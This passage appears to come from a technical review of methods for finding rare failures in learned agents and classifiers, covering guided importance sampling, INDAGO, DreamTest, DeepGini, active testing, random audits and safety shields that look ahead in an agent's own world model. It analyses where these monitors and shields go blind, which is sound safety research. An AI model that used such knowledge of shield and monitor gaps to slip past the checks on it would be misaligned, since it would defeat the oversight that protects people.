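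Uesato and colleagues anticipated the concern about coverage. They argued that if the predictor had badly neglected some failures, the large weights on those failures would have made the estimates vary wildly, and this did not happen. In an ordinary test this argument is weak, because the large weights have no effect until the test encounters one of those failures. It is stronger in their experiments because they repeated the guided estimates many times and compared them with failure rates measured in 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

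Even so, an estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, so an estimate of half the true rate would pass. If the predictor in the example gave the second region a score ten times lower, the guided test would miss that region 97% of the time and still meet the 95% standard. Uesato and colleagues report that their method also outperformed random testing at tighter and looser margins, but an estimate that missed half the risk would count as wrong only if the margin were below a factor of two.

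They also gave two reasons why severe underestimates should be uncommon. First, a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. Second, their humanoid predictor compares each condition with similar ones in the record and moves towards a score of one half when it finds none. This helps prevent underestimates in unfamiliar conditions, but not for a new failure surrounded by recorded successes. Their main answer was that random testing often finds no failures at all in the number of tests that is practical to run, so even an imperfect guide is a large improvement.

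### Adding random tests to guided ones

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests in parallel. The tester uses the random estimate if the random tests find "at least several failures", and uses the guided estimate otherwise. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

The rule limits the amount of testing better than it protects against the predictor's blind spot. In the example, 10,000 random runs produce two failures on average. If "several" means at least three, the tester would use the guided estimate about two-thirds of the time, and that estimate is usually half the true rate. The random runs are still useful because they have a 63% chance of reaching the second region. If they do, a tester who checks the predictor's score for each random failure would find one scored at 0.000001, which is strong evidence of a blind spot.

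Another option is to build the random draws into the proposal, which statisticians call *defensive* importance sampling. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends it. If a share *a* of the draws follows the natural distribution, no failure can have a weight above 1/*a*. With half the draws random, a single failure in the second region raises the estimate to only 1.4 times the true rate instead of 5.5 times. But a test of 10,000 runs still misses that region about 58% of the time.

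In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a similar mixture to choose training scenarios for robots. They warn that reweighting cannot recover a scenario that was never selected. The approach has also spread to language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to estimate their rare errors. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create a proposal by altering the weights of the model under test.

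### INDAGO: changing conditions instead of ranking them

Uesato and colleagues could choose only among the conditions they had drawn. Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) presented INDAGO, a tool that changes conditions step by step to raise their predicted risk. It can start from random conditions or from recorded failures. One version uses a *hill climber*, which keeps improving a single condition, and another uses a *genetic algorithm*, which combines and alters a population of them. Both can use the predictor to find the change that would raise the risk most, such as turning a car to face away from its parking space. The agent must still be run in the simulator to determine whether it fails.

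Biagiola and Tonella compared the methods on a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. Each method proposed 100 conditions per test. The table shows the average number of failures for INDAGO's two strongest versions, both of which start from recorded failures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
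| INDAGO, hill climber | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found more failures, but Biagiola and Tonella preferred the hill climber because its failures were more varied. They grouped the failures by how the agent behaved. In driving, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures were heavily concentrated in a few groups, while the hill climber's 11 were spread across all of them.

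The predictors missed most of the failures in held-out episodes from the training records, flagging only 17% of the parking failures, 48% of the humanoid failures and 12% of the driving failures. Biagiola and Tonella had favoured predictors that raise few false alarms, reasoning that a search needs only a useful direction. That makes sense for finding failures quickly, but it gives no assurance about the failures that the predictor does not flag.

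They also trained new agents in easier settings, so that the final versions rarely failed in the conditions where earlier versions had failed. Replaying those conditions found only one or two failures per task. A hill climber starting from random conditions found 3 in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. Its predictor was trained on how close each episode came to failure, so it could also learn from near misses. The search can therefore work even when the earlier and final versions fail in different conditions, as long as similar features make a condition difficult for both.

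A later tool, INDAGO-Nexus, makes variety an explicit goal of the search. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, report median results over 50 repetitions. In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 compared with 14.5) but more distinct types (7 compared with 5). For the self-driving car it found 5.5 types compared with 3, while for the humanoid both tools found only one. INDAGO-Nexus gets the extra variety by steering the search away from failures it has already found, though it still uses the same predictor to estimate which conditions are risky.

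### DreamTest: imagined episodes, old labels and replayed failures

INDAGO's predictor uses only the initial condition and outcome of each training episode. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the steps in between, training a world model that includes a copy of the agent's behaviour. For a new initial condition, the tool simulates several episodes in this model and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. It then runs the riskiest conditions in the real simulator, so errors in the world model can make it miss failures but not report false ones.

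On the same three tasks, each method could run 50 conditions in the simulator. DreamTest combined ten world models and found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing combinations of predictor and search found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

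DreamTest's predictions were less useful in some unfamiliar conditions, but not all. For ordinary parking layouts, it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That fell to 63% when the target was a parking space that was never a target in the training data, but was still 81% with unfamiliar starting positions.

Xu and colleagues also found two problems with earlier evaluations. The first was that researchers had tested their predictors against outcomes recorded during training, although the agent had changed since then. When Xu and colleagues ran the final agents again in the recorded conditions, the outcome changed in 2.0% of the parking episodes, 7.9% of the humanoid episodes and 10.0% of the driving episodes. When tested against the new outcomes, every predictor scored lower in parking, at least on the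 study's main measure. Scores changed little for the humanoid, and most predictors scored higher in driving. Part of the drop in parking occurred because the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, and the main measure tends to give lower scores when failures are rarer.

The second, more serious problem was that searches starting from recorded failures can return those same failures, which earlier evaluations counted as discoveries. In driving, DreamTest combined with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of recorded ones. The other 3.8 covered about one type of behaviour. Ranking a fresh random sample, as Uesato and colleagues had done, found 12.2 new failures of nearly five types. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate predictor kept the genetic algorithm close to known failures, while less accurate predictors let it move further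 away and find more variety.

The re-run episodes directly test the assumption that old and new failures are related. In parking, 20 conditions went from success to failure, so about 30% of the final agent's failures had earlier been recorded as successes. The share was about 44% for driving and 57% for the humanoid. Training does not explain all of the changes in the driving and humanoid simulators, where the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next. But the old labels used to train a predictor mark all these conditions as safe.

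One remedy is to collect new failures from the final agent. *BlinkMimic* (2026) does this while training humanoid robots to imitate movements. The paper reports that failures recorded under noisy training conditions poorly predict failures in actual use, so its method regularly tests the robot's controller as it will be deployed and directs 15% of the practice towards the places where it fails. This is practical when failures are fairly common, as in the three DreamTest tasks. But if an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, 10,000 new runs have about a 91% chance of containing no failures.

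## Tests chosen by the model's own confidence

A failure predictor needs a record of past failures, which a team testing someone else's finished model may not have. But many models attach a probability to each answer, so testers can start with the least confident answers. This saves labour, because an image classifier can process 100,000 photographs quickly, but a person has to look at each one to establish the right answer. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

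### How an uncertainty score works

Feng and colleagues' score, also called DeepGini, uses only the probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible classes:

score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities will differ. If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64, close to the three-class maximum of 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.04. Testers sort the photographs by score and label the highest-scoring ones first.

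On a standard set of handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984 on a scale where 1 means all the misclassified images are ranked first and 0 means they are all ranked last. The best rival method, which used activity inside the network, scored 0.658.

Sorting by uncertainty works well if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Suppose a calibrated classifier is 60% confident about 1,000 photographs and 99% confident about another 9,000. It makes about 400 errors in the first group and 90 in the second. Testers who label only the first group find about four-fifths of the errors by labelling a tenth of the photographs.

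Suppose the training photographs included no white dogs, and the classifier calls every white dog a cat with 98% confidence. Each of these errors has a score of 0.04, so the testers reach them only after all the less confident answers, most of which are correct. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), which uses the white dog as its example, calls such confident errors *unknown unknowns* and errors made with low confidence *known unknowns*.

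Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared 23 existing ways of choosing test inputs with their own method, DuFP. The table shows how early DeepGini and DuFP found the errors. Random order scores about 50, and a perfect order scores 100 minus half the percentage of inputs the model gets wrong. Half the inputs in each "altered" set are ones the experimenters changed to fool the model.

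| Test set | DeepGini, ordinary inputs | DeepGini, altered set | DuFP, altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 83.7 | 51.6 | 66.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.7 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet-100) | 86.9 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| News articles (AGNews) | 85.1 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 90.7 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

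On three of the altered image sets, DeepGini did no better than random ordering. Feng and colleagues had found that it did better than random ordering on altered digits, where it scored 0.991. The two studies used different networks and partly different attacks, and some attacks leave a model much more confident in its wrong answer than others.

DuFP also measures how far an input lies from the training examples of the class the model chose. A white dog that the model confidently labels a cat might still be unlike any cat in the training data. But DuFP measures this distance using the network's own internal features, so if the network represents white dogs in the same way as white cats, both the confidence and the distance will look normal. *FAST* (2024) also tries to expose more of these confident errors, by recalculating the uncertainty from selected internal features. In Li and colleagues'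 comparison, its average rank was 8.3, worse than DeepGini's 6.3.

### Looking for confident errors directly

People can look for confident errors without using the model's ranking. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid them more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Players could submit kinds of pages that were missing from the training data, which reordering an existing test set cannot supply. The confident errors were often systematic, with many in the same region of the classifier's inputs.

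Later work partly automated the search. The method in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* divides the confident predictions into clusters of similar cases. A person labels a few cases from each cluster, and the method then concentrates on the clusters where errors turn up, while still sampling the others. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* has people search again. It approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules and challenges workers to find cases that contradict them. A rule such as "white and furry means cat" would make the missing white dogs fairly obvious.

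A calibrated model will make about four errors among 200 answers given with 98% confidence, so finding a few confident errors does not prove that a model's confidence is wrong. Forty would point to a blind spot. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) criticises an earlier search method that rewarded finding varied, highly confident errors. A much simpler search, which picked the most uncertain of the eligible cases, performed better, and the paper attributes this to flaws in the earlier method's reward.

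### STARLA: an agent's certainty as a search signal

An agent that acts step by step also has a kind of confidence, which is how strongly it prefers its chosen action to the next best one. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a tool called STARLA. At each step, the tool subtracts the runner-up's probability from that of the chosen action, then averages these gaps over the episode. If the agent chooses between left and right with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is 0.10, and a small change in what it observes may reverse the choice.

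STARLA uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes with low certainty, low reward or a high predicted probability of failure. It changes individual states and splices episodes together at equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if the agent assigns each available action a similar value in both. The failure predictor also uses these groups of equivalent states to represent each episode.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two small agents. One balances a pole on a cart and fails if the cart leaves its track. The other drives a car between two hills and fails if it crosses the left border. The larger budgets in the table include the random episodes that STARLA needs to start.

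| Agent and number of episodes | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart, 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Car, 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Car, 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

These gains are modest compared with the speed-ups of Uesato and colleagues, partly because failures were common. The cart agent failed in a third of the random episodes, which leaves little room for improvement. The figures count failed episodes rather than failure modes. The study also did not test how much the certainty score contributed on its own.

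Grouping states by the agent's own values could give the failure predictor the same blind spots as the agent. If the delivery van's program assigns the same values to an empty road and to a road blocked by a white trailer, both scenes fall into one group, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. Zolfagharian and colleagues checked for this and found that the states within a group were physically similar. Their predictors were also 97% and 99% accurate at a suitable level of grouping. But both agents had far less to overlook than they would in a street scene, because only four numbers describe the cart's state and two describe the car's.

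### Active testing: a second model to doubt the first

The methods so far look for failures. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of the same name, which instead estimates a model's average error from as few labels as possible. Ideally, it would sample each case in proportion to its expected loss, a measure of how wrong the model is likely to be. Computing this loss requires the probabilities of the true answers, which are unknown before labelling, so a second model, the *surrogate*, estimates them.

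The model under test could serve as its own surrogate, but then the two would never disagree. Take the white dog again, with probabilities of 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here 0.02 for cat and 3.91 for dog. By the model's own probabilities, the expected loss is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3.91 ≈ 0.10.

If a different surrogate gives dog a probability of 0.6, the expected loss is

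0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 3.91 ≈ 2.36.

The tester is now 24 times as likely to choose the photograph. When the model is evenly split between cat and dog, the expected loss is 0.69 with any surrogate, so the expected loss of the confident error has gone from well below that of the doubtful cases to well above it.

To correct for the deliberate choice of hard cases, Kossen and colleagues use importance sampling, adjusted because no case is labelled twice. With *N* cases in the pool and a budget of *M* labels, the *m*th label has the weight

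1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where *q* is the probability with which the tester chose that case from those still unlabelled. Under purely random choice, *q* is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. As in defensive importance sampling, every case keeps a minimum chance of selection, which limits the weights.

In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. Using its own uncertainty to choose test cases gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate for choosing test cases was a random forest, a simple model of a different kind that also took less compute to run. In experiments with full-sized training sets, the surrogate was a group of separately trained networks. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier image sets, and about half as many on the hardest. Variety seemed to matter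 more than power, since five small networks made a better surrogate than one large network. The group also gave high expected losses to most of the confident mistakes that the original model's own uncertainty missed.

Retraining a language-model surrogate after every label would take too much compute. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it afterwards. On four text-classification tasks, this cut the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On a harder set of exam questions, a 4-billion-parameter model from another family was an especially good surrogate.

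The method failed when a 70-billion-parameter model guided the testing of the same model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews on which the model's loss was highest and found that 75% had the wrong label, so most of the model's confident "errors" were the labellers' mistakes. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked even with the bad labels.

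*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that the weighted estimators did no better than random sampling when the tested model's answers ran to several words or more. The paper's method groups questions by how much a surrogate's answers vary in meaning, then labels more questions from groups that are large or whose errors vary widely. This consistently reduced the estimation error, though the experiments covered only questions whose answers can be converted to a standard form.

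Overconfidence can still misallocate labels. Suppose a model answers 900 questions confidently and 100 doubtfully, and 1% of the confident answers and half of the doubtful ones are wrong. The ideal allocation assigns 64% of the labels to the confident group because it is much larger. If the surrogate estimates that group's error rate at 0.01%, the share falls to 15%.

### Tests that do not depend on one agent's confidence

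For an agent, testers can instead look for states where a bad decision would do the most harm. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) describes a method that needs a model of the environment with the probability of each outcome of each action. For every state and action, the method computes the chance of staying safe for a set number of steps if the agent makes the best choices afterwards. A state's importance is the difference between this chance for its best action and for its worst. If braking leaves a 99% chance of staying safe and driving on leaves 10%, the importance is 0.89. On an empty road, where every action is about equally safe, the importance is close to zero.

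The tester checks what the agent does in the most important states, enters those decisions in the model and recalculates the ranking. The method can also give a guaranteed limit on the risk without checking every state, by assuming the worst behaviour in the unchecked ones. It doesn't use the agent's confidence, so states with a trailer that the van's program cannot detect would still rank high. But the environment model has to include the trailer, and nobody has a complete model of city traffic.

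Researchers can also use many agents to choose tests. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) had 15 trained agents attempt each candidate test in four simple video games. They kept tests that most agents failed but at least one passed. To keep the tests varied, they sorted them by how differently the agents behaved and how confident they were, then kept the hardest test in each category. This gave situations in which the agents were confident their own categories.

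They then ran the tests on 20 other agents. When the candidates came from an existing tool that searches for one agent's failures, tests selected with 15 agents had failure rates 5 to 17 percentage points higher than tests selected with one. The single-agent results also show how much failures can differ between agents. Of the tests that the first agent had failed, the other agents failed only about 24% in Breakout but 88% in Space Invaders.

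The rule that at least one agent must pass removes impossible tests, but it also removes any solvable test that all 15 agents fail. In Space Invaders, about 62% of the single-agent failures had no confirmed solution. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these were impossible, which is plausible because the agents were strong. But all the agents had learned by the same method, so some of the discarded tests may have revealed a shared blind spot.

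### A random audit of the skipped cases

Whatever guide the testers use, they can check a random sample of the cases it told them to skip. Suppose they examine *n* of these cases, get each verdict from something other than the model, and find no failures. If the true failure rate among the skipped cases is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

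because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%. A single failure in the sample would raise it to about 1.6%, and the testers cannot discard that sample and draw another until they get a clean one.

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate can still allow many failures. The van's developers simulated the 500 riskiest of their 10,000 scenarios and skipped the other 9,500. If an audit of 300 skipped scenarios found no collisions, the full 9,500 could still contain more than 90. In the original example they contained 20, and an audit of 300 would miss all of them about 53% of the time.

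The audit is even less informative about rare catastrophes. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the skipped situations leads to a fatal crash. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including one, yet a fleet that meets a million such situations a day would have about ten fatal crashes daily. To bring the 95% limit down to one in 100,000, the developers would need to audit 300,000 cases without finding a failure.

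## Safety shields that look ahead with the agent's own model

Testing before release can miss rare crashes, so developers may also want to check an agent's actions while it runs. A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that it predicts are unsafe. In the delivery van, it might apply the brakes when the driving program is about to pull out in front of a bus. The earliest shields for learning agents predicted what would happen next using a model that people had written separately from the agent. Later ones use the agent's own world model, which saves people from writing one but may leave out the same hazards that the agent overlooks.

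### A shield computed from a separate model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The developers supply a precise safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified model that covers every way the environment could respond to each action. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment responds in the worst way the abstraction allows. It finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

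One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

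Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent never breaks the safety rule, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. Both guarantees hold however badly the agent behaves, even before it has learned anything. But they require an abstraction that includes everything the real environment can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second but the abstraction assumed a lower maximum, the tank could overflow despite the shield.

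They tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, the water tank and the submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields for the first three took two seconds or less. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing without lowering the score. But these environments were easy to describe. The car's shield only needed information about which sides of the car were close to a wall, whereas a shield for the delivery van would need a model of city traffic.

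### Looking ahead in a simulator

If the agent runs in a simulator, the shield can use the simulator instead of a written model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and checked them on agents trained by five leading methods. Twenty-four of the rules were broken by every agent, and only four were satisfied by every agent. For example, every agent broke the rule against overheating the gun in *Assault*, though a player can prevent this by not firing.

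Giacobbe and Kroening's *bounded-prescience shield* runs the game's emulator a few steps ahead, trying every sequence of actions. The agent may then take the action it prefers among those that lead only to safe futures. The shield eliminated all violations of the rules that the two researchers had classed as simple. The agent only ranks the actions, so its blind spots do not affect which futures count as safe.

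The main drawback of looking ahead is the computation it requires. An Atari game allows up to 18 actions at each step, so there can be about 1.9 million sequences of five actions and nearly 7 billion billion sequences of fifteen. A short look-ahead also misses accidents that develop slowly. In *Bowling*, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Outside games, there is usually no exact simulator.

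### Imagining the future in the agent's world model

In He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, the shield looks ahead in the agent's world model instead, a method called *latent shielding*. The agent compresses what it observes into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and learns to predict how each action will change it. An additional network learns to label latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield goes through four steps:

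1. It starts from the current latent state and the action that the agent proposes.
2. It lets the agent's *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, continue for a few steps inside the world model, with some random noise.
3. It repeats this to produce 10 or 20 imagined futures.
4. It replaces the action if too many of those futures, for example more than 15%, contain an unsafe state.

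To find a replacement, the shield tries other actions until one leads to a safe imagined future. If none does, it picks an action at random. Following the agent's policy saves computation because the shield skips futures that the agent is unlikely to choose.

He and his colleagues tested the method in a grid with red squares to avoid, and on a car that has to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge. The car's controls sometimes stick, so it repeats its previous action. The table gives averages over five training runs, and "simulator shield" means bounded prescience.

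| Task and measure | No shield | Simulator shield | World-model shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid: reward | 13,148 | 12,468 | 15,067 |
| Fixed grid: violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fixed grid: violations in training | 2,306 | 0 | 1,262 |
| Changing grid: reward | 6,825 | 1,938 | 8,084 |
| Changing grid: violations per test episode | 33.7 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Changing grid: violations in training | 15,309 | 0 | 14,018 |
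| Cliff, controls stick half the time: reward | 6.63 | 7.10 | 8.10 |
| Cliff: violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Cliff: violations in training | 157.6 | 80.4 | 91.8 |

The world-model shield produced the highest reward in all three tasks. But when the controls stuck only a tenth of the time, it lowered the reward from 10.76 to 8.57. None of these three agents went over the cliff in testing.

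In the changing grid, the world-model shield prevented most violations in testing but only about 8% of those in training. He and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they are, unless it learns from other data beforehand. They also left the shield off at the start of training, because an untrained shield might rate every state as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. The world model would then never get the data it needs to improve.

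### Adding safety critics

A learned world model becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) therefore simulated only 15 steps with the model and added *safety critics*, networks that estimate how much danger lies ahead if the agent keeps following its policy. These critics resemble the failure predictors trained on an agent's earlier mistakes, but they can rate any state during an episode. Adding a critic's estimate to the end of each simulated future extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

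The method trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate danger and make the shield too cautious, but a real danger may get through if only one critic detects it. The agent also learns a backup policy trained only to avoid violations, and the shield switches to it when it rejects an action. For each decision, the shield checks 512 imagined futures and accepts the action only if at least 99% are safe, so at most five can be unsafe.

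In *Seaquest*, the shield cut violations during training from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. In *Assault*, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then repeated the test with a newer world model on five games:

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
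|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The reduction ranges from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. Each figure comes from a single training run of 10 million steps, so repeating the training could give quite different numbers. In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent with neither a world model nor a shield had only 108,000 violations. The higher scores probably reflect the choice of games, since avoiding hits and crashes usually helps a player score.

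Safety and reward conflict more in Safety Gym, where simulated robots drive to a series of goals past hazardous areas. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, compared shielded agents with one that learned under an adjustable penalty for violations. On the easiest course, the simplest shielded agent averaged 9,354 violations over five runs, compared with 24,996 for the penalized agent, and its reward was 17.3 compared with 19.2. On a harder course, it had 29,720 violations compared with 52,157, but the gap in reward was wider, at 10.6 compared with 15.8.

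Used alone, the shield made the rewards erratic. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the policy kept steering towards the goal while the shield kept braking, so they also penalised violations when training the policy.

In all these experiments, violations are counted in the environment. The totals therefore include violations from hazards that the world model missed, but they do not distinguish these from violations early in training or failures of the backup policy.

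### What the shield takes from the agent

A shield can reasonably use the agent's policy to predict the agent's next actions, because the policy is the best available source for what that particular agent will do. A reckless policy doesn't make the prediction less accurate, since the agent will in fact act recklessly. The prediction goes wrong only if the policy changes or if the shield applies it to an imagined situation that would not occur.

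The world model has to predict how the environment will respond, and using the agent's own model does not make those predictions more reliable. The agent learned the model from data it collected itself, so the model may omit any hazard the agent never met in training. The safety critics and the backup policy also learn inside this world model, so they are not independent checks.

Some of these errors are corrected during training. When the agent runs into a missed hazard, the environment records a violation and the world model learns from it. A false alarm can last longer, because the shield keeps the agent away from the place where it could learn that there is no danger. After training ends, missed hazards are no longer corrected this way, and for a van on a public road, the violation that exposed one would be a crash.

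Even plenty of data does not help if the latent state omits the hazard. If the van's program encodes a clear road and one blocked by the white trailer as almost the same numbers, its predictions for the two roads will also be almost the same, however many futures the shield samples. Training the model to predict violations helps the latent state keep the relevant details, but only for hazards that have already caused violations.

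He and colleagues found a possible example when they compared how well different agents' world models predicted the next ten frames in the grid. The agent trained with the simulator shield did worse than the one trained with the world-model shield. They suggest that it represented unsafe squares poorly because it had never entered one, or that learning to label unsafe states had improved the other agent's model. The evidence is weak because they judged the predictions by eye.

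The mathematical guarantees have the same gap. Goodall and Belardinelli extend their guarantees to agents that see only images, but the proof assumes that the latent state keeps all the information that past observations contain about the environment's true state. A program whose latent state leaves out the trailer does not meet that assumption.

### An error that more samples cannot remove

A shield's estimate of the violation probability can be wrong because it uses too few futures or because the model that generates them is wrong. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages, limits the sampling error. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

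m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent futures. For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, this gives ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060 futures.

More samples bring the estimate closer to the probability in the world model, which may differ from the true probability. Suppose the model's predictions are off at every step by 0.01 in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. Over 15 steps, the estimated violation probability may be off by as much as 15 × 0.01 = 0.15.

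A missing hazard can come close to this limit. Suppose the van has a 1% chance at each step of hitting something that its world model leaves out. The true chance of a crash within 15 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.14, but the chance under the model is zero. All 1,060 imagined futures are therefore safe, so a shield that requires 99% of futures to be safe approves the action. Sampling a million futures would give the same result.

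In their 2024 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli prove the same limit on model error, the number of steps times the error per step, which is 0.15 here. Their 2023 paper on approximate model-based shielding gives half that, 0.075. The missing hazard causes an error of 0.14, so the 2023 limit is too low and the 2024 limit is the one to use.

To keep the total error within ε, the 2024 theorem allows half of it for sampling and half for the model. For a total of 0.05 at 99% confidence, the shield needs

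(2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) ≈ 4,240 futures,

and the model's error per step must be at most 0.05/(2 × 15), or about 0.0017. The theorem states this condition in terms of a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which must not exceed ε²/(2n²) for *n* steps. Here that is about 0.0000056.

The experiments used 512 futures and allowed a total error of 0.09. At 99% confidence, a perfect model would need only 328 futures, but the theorem for learned models requires 1,309. With 512 futures, sampling alone can account for an error of 0.072. That leaves 0.018 for the model's error, or 0.0012 per step over the 15 imagined steps, without counting any error in the safety critics.

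Developers will find it hard to tell whether a world model is this accurate. They can measure its errors in situations the agent has recorded, but the theorem applies only if the limit holds in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that meeting this condition may require the agent to explore the entire state space, although exploring only the parts that matter for safety may be enough.

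For simple environments, the 2023 paper on approximate model-based shielding gives a formula for how much data the model needs. In a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, limiting the model's error per step to 0.0017 with 99% confidence takes about 46 million trials of each action in a square. The formula is cautious, and a real model may need far less data. Many errors, such as a wrong prediction about the colour of the sky, also have no effect on safety.

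### Reducing the dependence, and what it costs

Goodall and Belardinelli require 99% of imagined futures to be safe in order to promise a 90% chance of staying safe. This stricter threshold leaves a margin for error, but it also makes the shield block some safe actions, which can slow learning. The margin helps when the model underestimates a danger, but not when it misses the danger completely. If no imagined future contains a crash, any threshold strict enough to block the action would block every other action too.

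Developers can train an *ensemble* of world models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can work, since separately trained networks helped expose confident mistakes in active testing. Five models need roughly five times as much computation, both in training and before every action, unless they share parts. If they all learn from the same agent's data, they may all leave out the same hazards. The same cases can also be hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee argued about separately written programs.

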